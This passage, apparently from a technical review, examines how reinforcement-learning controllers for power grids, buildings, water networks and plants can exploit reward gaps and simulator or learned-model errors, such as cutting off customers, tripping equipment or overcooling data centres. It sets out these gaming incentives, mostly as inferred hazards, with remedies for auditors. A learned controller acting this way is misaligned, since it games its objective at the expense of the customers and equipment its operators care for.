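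The same policy also shows the limits of a hard constraint. The manufacturer wants each heat-and-power unit to run for at least three hours on average, so the software blocked any command that would stop a unit sooner, regardless of the penalty weights. In simulation the average run was 4.4 hours, which met the requirement but was far below the 15.6 hours under the old controls. Longer runs would have reduced wear, but the constraint enforced only the minimum.

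### What it costs to cut off customers

Load shedding means disconnecting customers on purpose when a power system can't supply everyone. A grid controller's reward has to include a penalty for it, and if that penalty is lower than the cost of generating the power, the controller gets more reward by disconnecting customers. *A unified decision making framework for supply and demand management* (2017) describes the extreme case for a group of microgrids that can sell power to one another. When the penalty for unmet demand is zero, each microgrid maximises its profit without serving any of its customers. This hazard is inferred from the formula, and the paper mentions it to explain why the penalty is there.

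A price can also be high enough most of the time and still fail at the peak. In the power-station scheduling problem of *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a generator producing p units of power costs ap² + bp + c, and each unit of unmet demand costs a fixed amount. The cost of producing one more unit is 2ap + b, which rises with output. With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 20, the next unit costs 40 at an output of 100 and 80 at an output of 300. If the price of shedding is 60, the best policy serves everyone until the output reaches 200 and then starts cutting people off, probably on the coldest evening of the year. A test on ordinary days would show nothing wrong. (The printed formula for the total reward also omits the shutdown cost that the accompanying text includes. It may be a misprint, but it is a good reason to compare a paper's formula with its code.)

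Some designers set these weights for numerical convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) bases its weights on keeping all four parts of the reward at the same order of magnitude. One part is the cost of generation, counted only in the sections of the grid that are still working, and another is a penalty proportional to the share of load lost. Suppose that full generation costs 1 and the penalty for a total blackout is also 1. Losing a tenth of the grid then adds a penalty of 0.1 but removes about 0.1 of generation cost, so the two terms roughly cancel. A separate bonus for finishing with more load connected discourages losing load, but whether it is large enough depends on the constants chosen for each grid. This hazard is again inferred.

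The commands available to a policy affect how such a flaw would show up. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026), the policies control only batteries, while a formula sets the generators and sheds any load that remains unserved. Discharging a battery costs $0.20 per megawatt-hour in the reward. If the price of shedding were lower than that, the best policy in an outage would be to keep the batteries charged while customers went without power, and the logs would contain no command to disconnect anyone. The paper notes that a higher shedding price leaves less load unserved.

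Unmet demand may also be missing from the results. *AutoGrid AI* (2025) reports that a policy for a microgrid in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, cost 23,156 Canadian dollars over a test month, while a baseline that the paper calls optimal cost 23,829. A learned policy shouldn't beat a true optimum for the same problem, so the two methods may have faced different constraints, or the baseline may not have been optimal. The paper's interpretation assumes that all the load was met. That may be correct, but an auditor should ask how much energy went unserved before accepting the saving.

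The closest example to an observed case comes from emergency control of power grids. After a short circuit, a grid's voltage can stay low for seconds, and shedding some load helps it recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee et al., 2020) uses a standard that requires the voltage to return to 80% of nominal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. The paper's original reward subtracts 1,000 if the voltage is still below 95% more than four seconds after the fault clears. Before that, it subtracts only a weighted penalty for the voltage shortfall and another for the load shed, so a policy can trade one against the other. Between 1.5 and 4 seconds, a policy can therefore break the standard and incur only the smaller shortfall penalty instead of losing 1,000.

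In a test on a simulated 39-bus grid, a policy trained on this reward failed to bring three of the four monitored buses to 90% in time, and two of those also missed the 95% deadline. On a real grid, such a slow recovery can stall motors and spread the disturbance. The behaviour fits the gap in the reward, but it could also come from imperfect training. The comparison does not show that meeting the deadlines would have scored lower, so the case remains labelled an inferred hazard.

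Vu and colleagues fixed the problem with a separate safety term based on the worst bus. Its weight doubles after any training round with a violation and halves after a round without one. The new policy met the standard in the same test and also did better on a fault it had not seen in training. An adjustable weight saves the designer from guessing the right value, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will always hold. Methods of this kind usually satisfy a constraint only on average. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls this "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

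Another remedy is to rank outcomes so that no saving can compensate for a violation. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Curative Curtailment with Partial Measurement Availability*, Wolf, Böttcher and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to relieve overloads on a model of a real low-voltage grid in northern Germany by curtailing (cutting back) generation and demand. The reward is negative for any step with a violation and zero or more for any other step, however much power the policy curtails. The policy resolved all but 22 of 7,041 problem cases. It also curtailed more than a conventional optimiser would have, probably because the reward ranks safety first, though part of the excess may be due to the policy having measurements from only 7% of the grid's nodes.

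### When tripping the plant pays

Many simulators end an episode early if the plant trips, meaning that it shuts down because some limit has been crossed. If every step of normal running has a negative reward, an early end also puts a stop to the losses. Suppose that each step costs c, that N steps remain, and that the discount factor is g, so that a cost k steps ahead counts for g^k of its full value. Running to the end costs

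c + cg + cg² + … + cg^(N−1) = c(1 − g^N)/(1 − g)

Tripping immediately costs only the shutdown penalty, P. The policy therefore gains by tripping the plant whenever

c(1 − g^N)/(1 − g) > P

A day of five-minute steps has N = 288. With c = 1 and g = 0.99, the left side is about 94, so a penalty of 50 is too small to deter the controller from tripping the plant at the start of the day. The same penalty is sufficient once 68 or fewer steps remain, so a test covering only the last few hours of the day would miss the problem. The result also depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, the whole day's discounted running costs are only 20, and a penalty of 50 is ample. At 0.999, they are 250. Raising the discount factor to make a policy plan further ahead can therefore make tripping the plant worthwhile even if the reward is unchanged.

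Real equipment has no episode to end, but a policy trained this way would still push the plant towards whichever limit trips it soonest. The protection would then shut the plant down, and the building or process would lose its supply. Repeated hard stops also wear out machinery. The direct danger would be small if the protection worked, but the policy would routinely rely on it. For industrial plants, this hazard is inferred.

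A safe penalty is easy to calculate. However long the episode, the discounted losses from running total at most c/(1 − g), which is 100 in the example, so a penalty at least that large removes the incentive to end the episode early, provided c is the largest loss at any step. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) uses the same idea outside industry. When an episode fails, the learning algorithm receives a final value scaled by 1/(1 − g), roughly as if the bad final state had lasted forever. On a real particle accelerator, the reward in *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) includes an interlock term that strongly penalises losing the beam. The size of such a penalty also affects how well training works. In *ModelicaGym* (2019), where a policy learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart,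 the largest of three penalties for dropping the pole gave the best results.

Ending an episode early is sometimes the intended behavior. The water-pump controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) receives a large bonus for choosing to do nothing three times in a row, which ends the episode. The designers wanted the policy to find good pump speeds and then leave them unchanged, and the pumps keep running after the episode ends.

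### When running pays too well

A positive reward for running reverses the incentive. At 1 point per step, stopping the plant at the start of the day forfeits the same 94 points, even when stopping is the right decision. Such a reward favors keeping a machine running through a developing fault, as long as the simulator neither trips the machine nor penalizes the damage. This is potentially more dangerous than needless tripping because the equipment keeps running with a fault.

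*The reinforcement learning-based multi-agent cooperative approach for the adaptive speed regulation* (2020) describes a reward for controlling the speed of a steel pickling line, where strips of steel pass through acid to remove scale. The agent receives a positive reward for extra speed, while breaking a constraint brings a penalty and what the paper calls the "death" of the agent. The best policy therefore runs as close to the limits as it can without crossing them. By the last of an episode's 20 strips, the agent has almost no future reward left to lose, so the penalty alone has to deter a violation. An optional extra term, based on how close the line is to its limits, can provide a safety margin at some loss of speed. No exploitation of this reward is on record.

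Penalising shutdowns without rewarding useful work can produce a policy that does nothing useful. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander trained only to avoid emergency stops. A supervisor triggered a stop when the lander descended too fast near the ground, so the lander learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. The industrial equivalent would be a unit that idles safely and makes no product.

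A time limit can have the same result. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulated pedestrian whose reward is the negative of the energy it uses. Standing still uses energy, but walking to the goal uses more per second. If the episode is less than twice as long as the walk would take at the most efficient speed, standing still until time runs out gives the highest reward. The same problem could arise in a plant whose start-up uses a lot of energy, if training episodes were too short to include the benefit. The paper adds a final penalty for the estimated energy still needed to reach the goal, but if the estimate is based on very slow progress, the penalty can be large enough to destabilise training.

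Both incentives depend on the episode ending, so another remedy is to let it continue. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, the old rule-based controller takes over if the temperature in the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, and the policy resumes when the temperature recovers. For this to work in training, the reward has to include the costs incurred while the fallback controller runs. Otherwise the policy could gain by triggering the fallback during the most expensive hours, much as Foerster's StarCraft agents left the fighting to the built-in AI.

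## Simulator errors that make damaging operation look good

An engineer can check a reward by reading it, but errors in a simulated plant are harder to find because they are in the solver's code and in the performance curves that users supply. A practical way to look for them without training a controller is to hold each command at its lowest and then its highest value, record what every component consumes, and see which component makes an extreme setting look efficient. Someone who knows the equipment can then judge whether the real component behaves that way.

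### A data centre that is cheapest at its coldest

A user of Unmet Hours, a question-and-answer site for people who simulate buildings, reported in *2ZoneDataCenterHVAC_wEconomizer Power optimization always at lower setpoint* (2023) that the best way to save energy in a simulated data centre was always to choose the lowest cooling setpoint available. The user was applying reinforcement learning to a model in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, through Sinergym, an open-source testbed that Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024) present in *Sinergym*. Colder air cut the servers' power significantly, while the power for cooling rose by much less. The user asked whether the EnergyPlus model was flawed and how to fix it, but the question is listed without an answer.

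The EnergyPlus documentation hosted by Big Ladder Software explains where such a saving comes from. The power of the servers' processors is

P_CPU = P_design × s × f(load, T_in)

P_design is their power at full load and the design air temperature, and s is the share of the equipment that is switched on. The curve f depends on the computing load and T_in, the temperature of the air entering the servers. A second curve gives the airflow through the servers from the same two inputs, a third converts airflow into fan power, and a final formula adds the losses in the power supply. The user supplies all of these curves, so the simulated saving from a cold hall depends on them, and EnergyPlus has no independent physics to check it against.

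A made-up example shows how much depends on the curve. Suppose the servers draw 1,000 kW with air at 27 °C, including 100 kW for their fans, and the power supply loses another 10%. All of this becomes heat. The cooling plant removes 5 kW of heat per kilowatt of electricity at 27 °C and 4 kW at 17 °C. With a steep curve, processor power falls by 1% per degree of cooling and the server fans slow to 80% of their speed, which roughly halves their power. With a shallow curve, processor power falls by 0.1% per degree and the fans don't slow down.

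| Power in kW (illustrative) | 27 °C | 17 °C, steep curve | 17 °C, shallow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 900 | 810 | 891 |
| Server fans | 100 | 51 | 100 |
| Power-supply losses | 100 | 86 | 99 |
| Cooling | 220 | 237 | 273 |
| Total | 1,320 | 1,184 | 1,363 |

The cold hall uses 136 kW less than the warm one under the steep curve, but 43 kW more under the shallow one. Each kilowatt on the server side takes 1.2 kW in total at 27 °C and 1.25 kW at 17 °C, so the cold hall uses less power overall only if cooling reduces server-side power by more than 4%, or 0.4% per degree. An error of half a percent per degree in the curve can therefore change which temperature command is best.

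The curve in the user's model may still be right. Real servers do draw more power in warm air, because their fans speed up and their chips leak more current. The word "economizer" also appears in the model's name. An economizer cools the hall with outdoor air when the weather allows, which reduces the energy needed to supply cold air. In *IT Equipment*, another user asked in 2021 why EnergyPlus uses this formula and whether it came from a publication, and Unmet Hours lists no answer to that question either. The controller's preference for the coldest setting was observed, but the flaw behind it is unconfirmed. Measuring the power of a few real servers at several air temperatures would give strong evidence on whether the curve is right.

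Two features of EnergyPlus are also worth checking. The first is that each curve can have a minimum and a maximum output, and the program replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit, according to another part of the documentation at Big Ladder Software. If the curve for the cooling plant's electricity use reaches its maximum, the model understates how much electricity still colder settings would use. The second is an option for modelling uneven airflow, under which EnergyPlus controls the supply air and ignores the hall's cooling setpoint, so a policy's choice of that setpoint would have no effect. The user's setpoint did change the power, so that option was presumably off.

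Permanent overcooling would not necessarily harm a real hall. CoolSim, a vendor of data-centre modelling software, cites the engineering society ASHRAE's recommended minimum of 64.6 °F (18 °C) for air entering the servers and its allowable limit of 59 °F (15 °C), which CoolSim's note labels a maximum, evidently by mistake. If the modelled saving is false, the most likely result is a higher electricity bill. Condensation would be more serious. Air at 24 °C and 50% humidity starts to leave water on surfaces colder than about 13 °C, so humid air entering a very cold hall could wet the electronics. This is an inference, and the user reported no damage.

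A minimum setpoint of 18 °C would keep the policy out of that range. But it would not change the curve, so the policy would probably settle at 18 °C and the predicted saving would be no more reliable than before.

### Wear, ice and other missing physics

Many simulators have no formula for the processes that wear out or break a machine. The resulting hazards are all inferred.

Wear from frequent switching is the most common omission. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) provides a simulator of a real water system and three years of minute-by-minute data from when people ran it. It states that a schedule must avoid switching the pumps too often, to protect them, and must let the water in the tanks change over, to preserve its quality. A model that calculates only flows and electricity includes neither requirement. If the model has no penalty for starting a pump, a policy can benefit from starting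 one to save a single cent, and a policy that acts every minute could do so 720 times a day. Real motors heat up at each start, and sudden changes of flow send pressure waves through the pipes. A penalty per start or a minimum running time would prevent this, but someone has to choose the number, usually without good data on wear.

A model that tracks air temperature but not humidity can't simulate condensation. It represents a cold, dry pipe and a cold, dripping one identically, so training on it doesn't teach a policy to avoid condensation.

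Freezing is more dangerous to the equipment. A chiller that removes 1,000 kW of heat from 48 kg of water per second cools the water by about 5 °C, for example from 12 °C to 7 °C. At a third of that flow, the same heat removal would cool it by 15 °C, to −3 °C. Pump power rises with the cube of speed, so the lower flow also cuts it to about a twenty-seventh. A model that doesn't include ice would show a large energy saving, but in a real chiller the ice can burst the tubes.

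Modellers can easily believe that their software limits how cold a chiller's water gets when it doesn't. DesignBuilder's *Chiller EIR* describes an input for the lowest temperature of the water leaving a chiller, with a default of 2 °C, but notes that the field is "currently unused" in the version of the software it describes. A policy trained in that version would not have been subject to this limit, even if the modeller had entered one. On a real plant, the flow switches that Trane requires should stop the compressor when the flow drops too far, so as long as they work, the chiller is more likely to keep shutting down than to be damaged.

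An auditor can list the trips and alarms in the equipment's manual and look for each one in the simulator. If one is missing, the simulated plant will keep running under conditions where the real one would stop or break.

### Solver results that no real network could produce

A policy can also push a simulated plant into a state that the simulator's equations don't properly describe. The solver still returns numbers, which can show better results than a real plant would produce in that state.

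By default, EPANET, the US Environmental Protection Agency's water-network simulator, gives customers their full demand at all times. EPA's *Analyzing a Network* explains that this happens "even if negative pressures result", which the developers' notes on EPANET call "a physical impossibility". In a real network, the taps would run dry, and a pipe under suction can draw in dirty groundwater through its leaks.

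Slow pumps use less electricity, so the default setting could make a dry network look efficient. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a water network simulated with EPANET, and one term of its reward is the fraction of demand satisfied. Under the default setting, that term would stay at its maximum of 1 however slowly the pumps ran. EPANET 2.2 added an alternative in which the water delivered, D, depends on the pressure P:

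D = D_full × [(P − P_min) / (P_req − P_min)]^n

P_min is the pressure below which no water flows, and P_req is the pressure needed for full delivery. With illustrative values of P_min = 0 and P_req = 20 metres of water, and n = 0.5, a pressure of 5 metres delivers half the demand. The reward then falls as the pumps slow. An auditor can find out which version a policy was trained on by looking up a single setting. This hazard is also inferred.

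Another safeguard is to score pressure directly, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* does for its pump controller. Half of the score for a network state depends on the share of junctions with acceptable pressure, and 5/16 depends on pump efficiency. A junction just below the acceptable range counts the same as one with an impossible pressure. On the larger of the two networks, which has 399 junctions, one bad junction lowers the score by 0.00125, and a gain of 0.4 percentage points in relative efficiency would cancel that loss. The policy receives its final bonus for any score within 2% of a reference solution. If the reference is close to the maximum of 1, the policy could leave as many as 15 junctions out of range and still receive the bonus.

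The paper also compares the policy's final states with those of conventional optimisers, but the optimisers used the same hydraulic simulator, so the comparison can't expose an error in the hydraulics.

Software that corrects implausible results can make such an error harder to spot. DHI's *MU EPANET API Documentation* describes an option that corrects negative pressures by setting a floor at the pressure where water vaporises. An auditor who searched the corrected results for impossibly low pressures would find none, and would instead need to look for many junctions at exactly the same low pressure.

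The equivalent calculation for a power grid is the power flow, which works out the voltages and line currents for a given pattern of generation and demand. Its equations are nonlinear, so the solver finds the answer by repeated approximation. Sometimes it does not converge, either because the real grid would collapse or because the numerical method has failed. Many training environments then end the episode, which raises the questions about early termination discussed above. Continuing with old values or zeros would be worse, because a line that the simulator shows as carrying no current never counts as overloaded.

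*Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018) describes a simulated power grid whose reward includes minus the sum of (flow/limit)² over all lines. In a worked example with four substations, the intact grid scores −2.468. After a total blackout every flow is zero, so this term would be 0, its best possible value. The environment avoids this problem by ending the episode and returning a separate reward when customers are cut off, but the designer still has to set that reward low enough to discourage blackouts.

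Lerousseau also made simplifications that a policy could exploit without any failure of the solver. In the environment, the grid settles instantly after each change, and an optional faster calculation, the DC approximation, treats all voltages as close to normal. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that grid operators must always respect, which are the lines' thermal limits, the balance of generation and load, and a safe voltage range. Under the DC approximation, a policy could improve its reward by relieving an overloaded line with a switching action that lowered the voltage elsewhere.

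The environment also omits the "n−1" rule, under which operators keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single component. A policy trained without it can leave the grid one fault away from an overload without losing any reward. Overloads endanger people as well as equipment, because a hot line sags and, as Lerousseau notes, can arc to someone below. Replacing a melted line takes weeks and can cost millions of euros. These hazards are again inferred. Lerousseau left out the rule to save computing time. Checking the loss of each line in the environment's 118-substation grid would take 186 extra power-flow calculations per step. Running those checks only on a finished policy's commands would take much less computation, but the policy would not have learned to satisfy them.

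### Commands that cancel each other

Some simulators accept combinations of commands that no operator would give. In *Imitation Game*, Veith, Logemann and colleagues (2024) let a policy control every load and generator on a simulated medium-voltage grid. It had to hold the voltages near their nominal value using reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. At each node, the policy could inject up to 0.46 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and absorb up to 0.46 at the same time.

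If it did both, the voltage would stay the same while current circulated between the two devices. On a real grid, this would heat the equipment and use up capacity that might be needed during a fault. The reward depended only on voltages and how many nodes remained in service, so it did not penalize the wasted current.

Veith and colleagues report a learning problem rather than specification gaming, because the conflicting actuator commands lowered the policy's reward. The policy, trained with SAC alone, never reached the highest possible score. They explain that about 5,800 steps were not enough for it to learn that the actuators contradict each other. A second version did learn this. At each step, it used a model of the grid to compare the SAC policy's proposal with that of a simple voltage controller, and it learned from both proposals as well as from the actual result.

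The remaining hazard, which is inferred, is that the policy may use more current than necessary, because many pairs of commands produce the same voltage and the reward does not favor the pair with the least current. Having the policy choose a single net value for each node would remove the conflict between the two commands and leave the policy with less to learn. A building controller that can heat and cool the same room at once has similar freedom, but an energy term in its reward normally discourages doing both.

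### Two experiments in real buildings

How much do simulator errors matter once a controller runs real equipment? Two experiments seem to give opposite answers.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020) tested their own assumptions in a single-zone building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The building had solar panels, a battery and an air handler. Every 15 minutes the policy chose the temperature and flow of the supply air and the charging rate of the battery. The aim was to keep the room at 21–24 °C during the day at the lowest cost. Electricity cost $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, and $1.20 more per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 9 pm.

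One assumption was that equipment always follows the policy's commands. Prakash and colleagues connected the same controller to the real battery and to a simulated one that followed every command exactly. Over 24 hours, the energy cost was more than twice as high with the real battery. They don't trace the extra cost hour by hour, but a battery that delivers less than expected in the evening leaves the building buying power at ten times the base price. The comparison covers one day in one building, so the factor of two is a rough guide.

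A second assumption was that small errors in the training data would do little harm. The team trained one controller with calibrated figures for the supply fan's power and another with uncalibrated figures. The fan accounts for only about 8.5% of the building's load, yet the two controllers' supply-air temperatures differed by 3.87 °C on average, and the controller trained with uncalibrated figures kept the airflow at its minimum all day. However, the difference was even larger, at 4.28 °C, between two controllers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. Some of the difference attributed to calibration may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

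Prakash and colleagues show that a policy's expected performance can disappear when an assumption about the equipment fails. They don't report a controller that gained reward from an error in the model, so none of this is gaming.

*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), a summary by Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, describes how Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard at the university deliberately trained control policies on inaccurate models. They built four EnergyPlus models of one test house, varying the insulation and air leakage so that the rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30% from one another. They trained a policy on each model and ran all four policies in the real house. Every policy kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint, even though the real house also stored more heat than any of the models assumed.

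The Columbia policies had to hold a temperature, and thermometer readings let them continually correct their mistakes. The Berkeley controller, however, had to decide when to buy electricity, and a wrong forecast costs money before any measurement can reveal the error. Kerr and Howard themselves expect accuracy to matter more for shifting energy use to cheaper hours.

### When an error changes the best command

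Whether a model error can be exploited depends less on its size than on whether it changes the ranking of commands. Write R(a) for the reward that command a would earn on the real plant and e(a) for the simulator's error, so that the simulated reward is R(a) + e(a). If a is really better than b, the simulator ranks b first only when

e(b) − e(a) > R(a) − R(b)

An error that is the same for every command cancels out when commands are compared. In the data-centre example, suppose the shallow curve is the true one, so the warm hall is better by 43 kW. A simulator using the steep curve understates the cold hall's power by 179 kW and gets the warm hall's right, which makes the cold hall look better by 136 kW. If the simulator had instead overstated both by 500 kW, the warm setpoint would still have been chosen correctly, even though the electricity forecast would have been useless.

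The Columbia result fits this account. A model that overstates heat loss by 30% gives the wrong heating time, but turning the heating on is still the right response to a cold room. An error of similar size can reverse a decision about timing. At hypothetical energy prices of 20 cents in the afternoon and 30 cents in the evening, heating the house early saves money only if more than two thirds of the stored heat lasts until the evening. If 28% of the heat escapes in the model but the true figure is 30% higher, at about 36%, early heating looks profitable but loses money.

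Errors that always favour the same action are the most exploitable. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes one that arises when engineers control a single room and let it run colder in winter. The room then draws heat from its neighbours, whose heating has to supply more heat to compensate. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 reported controlling only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for this heat when reporting savings. A simulator that models one room and ignores heat from next door would contain the same error. The further the room drifts from its neighbours' temperature, the larger the false saving, so training would push the controller to widen the gap.

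The ranking test has limits. If simulated temperatures are 2 °C too low everywhere, the order of the commands may not change, but a policy that keeps just inside a temperature limit in the simulator will exceed it on the real plant. Small errors can also add up over an episode, so the inequality has to hold for whole sequences of commands. A simulator that matches ordinary operating records may still be badly wrong at extreme settings, which training explores but those records rarely include.

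An auditor can apply the test without knowing the true value of a doubtful parameter, by setting it to each end of its plausible range and finding the best fixed command for each. If the command stays the same, the uncertainty is probably harmless for that decision. If the command jumps from one end of its allowed range to the other, as it could with the server-power curve, someone should measure the parameter before training begins.

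## Policies that exploit learned plant models and logged data

Many plants have no physics simulator, so developers fit a model to the plant's operating records instead. This learned plant model is often a neural network with thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a quantity that an engineer could measure to check the model. The policy then trains inside the model, although some methods train it directly on the records. Both approaches are forms of offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy sends no commands to the plant during training.

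Operators keep a plant within a narrow range, so a model fitted to its records has little data outside that range. The model still returns predictions there, with no physical law to limit how wrong they can be. A physics simulator may have the wrong fan curve, but its energy balance still holds at settings no one has used. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, trained a controller for coal-fired power stations and named two sources of error in their learned model: some operating regions have too little data, and in others the model fits badly because it is too simple or the process is too complex. Longer records help only with the first problem. Parts of a power station are also too hot and highly pressurised for sensors to capture everything, so the records leave out some of what determines the next state.

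### How maximising selects the errors

Suppose a model predicts the power saving from ten cooling setpoints that no operator has tried. Each would actually save 100 kW. The model's errors are random and average zero, and it predicts savings of 94, 102, 99, 108, 97, 104, 100, 93, 101 and 102 kW. A policy that takes the highest prediction chooses the fourth setpoint, which looks best only because the model overestimates its saving the most. If the operators' usual setpoint saves 104 kW, and the model predicts that correctly, the policy still switches to the setpoint with the predicted saving of 108 kW and saves only 100 kW.

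The model in this example has no overall bias, but choosing the maximum introduces one, which grows with the number of options. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 kW, the largest of ten errors averages about 7.7 kW and the largest of a thousand about 16 kW. The coal-fired units in *DeepThermal* have 70 to 100 main control variables, so the number of untried combinations is very large.

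Methods that train on the records without a plant model have the same problem in their critic, the network that predicts future reward. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, explain how it arises. A common training rule moves the critic's estimate Q for command a in state s towards

r + g × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, g is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over every possible command a′, including commands that never appear in the records. Durkin and colleagues describe the result as gross overestimation, with policies that "exploit this non-existing value".

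The overestimate also compounds, because each estimate becomes part of the target for an earlier one. If taking the maximum adds an error of b at every step, the total builds up to gb/(1 − g), which is nine times b when g is 0.9. A policy that trains on a live plant would eventually try the overrated command and receive a lower reward than the critic predicted, which would correct the critic. Offline training lacks this correction because the policy cannot try the command on the plant.

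### A small average error that hid a large one

The clearest observed case is in *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, in which Guo, Fu and colleagues used a detailed physics simulation of a one-room building in Chicago in place of a real one. They fitted simpler models to data from this simulation, trained policies on those models and then ran the policies in the detailed simulation. Every 15 minutes the policy chose a fan speed, which controlled how much cold air entered the room. The reward penalized energy cost, the square of any temperature violation and changes in fan speed.

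One of the fitted models used decision trees. Its training data covered a month, including two weeks of random fan speeds, and its typical error on a test day was only 0.94 °C. At low fan speeds, however, it predicted temperatures that were too low. The policy learned to turn the fan down, which saved energy while the predicted temperature stayed acceptable, but the room in the detailed simulation became very hot. Guo and colleagues don't report how hot it became or how this policy scored.

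The training data was extended to three months, and three models were compared. The thermal-circuit model treats the building as a few heat stores connected by resistances and keeps a simple energy balance. The other two learn only from the data.

| Model used for training | Mean error (°C) | Largest error (°C) | Best reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal circuit | 2.18 | 5.66 | −638 | −754 |
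| Decision trees | 1.56 | 14.69 | −582 | −1,747 |
| Neural network | 2.61 | 25.35 | −638 | −1,378 |

The errors were measured at random fan speeds. The rewards come from testing the policies in the detailed simulation throughout training, over six runs with different random seeds. For comparison, the building's ordinary rules scored −747. The decision-tree model had the lowest mean error, but its policies produced both the best single result and the worst average. Their rewards kept fluctuating in the detailed simulation after settling in the training model, so the training curve did not show the instability. Guo and colleagues suggest that large errors at some fan speeds may explain it.

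Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, also found that a model's prediction error was a poor guide to control, in this case of a simulated fusion reactor. They collected four datasets from a physics solver for a tokamak, fitted models to them and trained policies in those models. They then ran each policy in the original solver under six conditions, for up to 400 steps (0.4 seconds). The model with the lowest prediction error, 0.381 on a normalised scale, produced a policy that lasted only 43% of the run in its worst condition. A policy trained in a model with an error of 0.708 lasted at least 94% of the run in every condition.

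Policies trained with random noise added to the commands completed fewer runs (5 of 24) than policies trained without it (19 of 24), although such noise is commonly used to make policies more robust. Shi and colleagues mention model exploitation as a possible effect of limited data but don't test for it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there was only one policy per set-up and one run per condition.

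### What the exploitability theorem proves

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a general reason to expect such failures. A model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the inequality for a hackable reward holds with returns on the plant and in the model in place of the true and proxy returns:

J_plant(π) > J_plant(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

This is the ranking test for single commands, extended to whole policies. The main theorem guarantees that such a pair exists under three conditions:

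- The set of allowed policies contains an open region, meaning that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to it.
- Neither the plant nor the model gives all the policies the same value.
- The plant and the model don't rank all the policies identically.

The proof compares the direction of improvement in the model with that on the plant. If a small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. A model can avoid reversed pairs only if the two directions agree everywhere, and the paper proves that the rankings are then identical. The theorem therefore rules out a model that treats some policies as equal when their returns on the plant differ, but never reverses a pair.

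Restricting training to good policies doesn't help, because the result also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best. It also holds among nearly deterministic policies. Restricting training to a short list of policies doesn't ensure safety either, because the paper shows by counterexample that the guarantee for rewards on finite lists does not carry over.

As with hackable rewards, training may never find a reversed pair, and the reversal may not matter. By this definition, a model is exploitable even if the two policies it ranks in the wrong order differ by only a hundredth of a kilowatt. The proof also assumes that states and commands are finite in number and that the policy observes the full state, whereas plants have continuous measurements and missing sensors.

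To deal with size, the paper counts a reversal only if both gaps exceed a tolerance ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest difference between the model's and the plant's probabilities for the next state, over all states and commands. Even when δ is small, the guarantee gives little protection at long horizons. If δ is 0.01 and the horizon is 11 steps, the guarantee rules out reversals larger than 1, when the highest possible return is 11. At 100 steps, it rules out only reversals larger than about 50, when the highest possible return is 100.

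The formula is hard to apply to a plant. Since δ is a worst case over every command, records of ordinary operation aren't enough to determine it. δ also doesn't account for how close a wrong prediction is. If 20.0 °C and 20.1 °C count as separate states, and the model always predicts 20.1 °C when the plant reaches 20.0 °C, δ is 1, its maximum, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps.

### What the industrial tests found

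Hein, Depeweg and colleagues at Siemens built the Industrial Benchmark, a public test for controllers, and described it in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017). It has three adjustable controls, an external load, hidden variables and noise, and part of the penalty for a command appears only five to nine steps later. The reward equals minus consumption minus three times a quantity called fatigue. The benchmark imitates the difficulty of running gas and wind turbines but does not model any real machine, so its scores provide no evidence about physical danger.

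Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created 16 datasets of 100,000 samples each from the benchmark. They generated the data with three existing policies, ranging from optimised to deliberately bad, and replaced anywhere from none to all of the policies' commands with random ones. They trained several algorithms on each dataset and reported the 10th percentile of the scores late in training, because a developer without access to the plant cannot reliably pick out the good policies.

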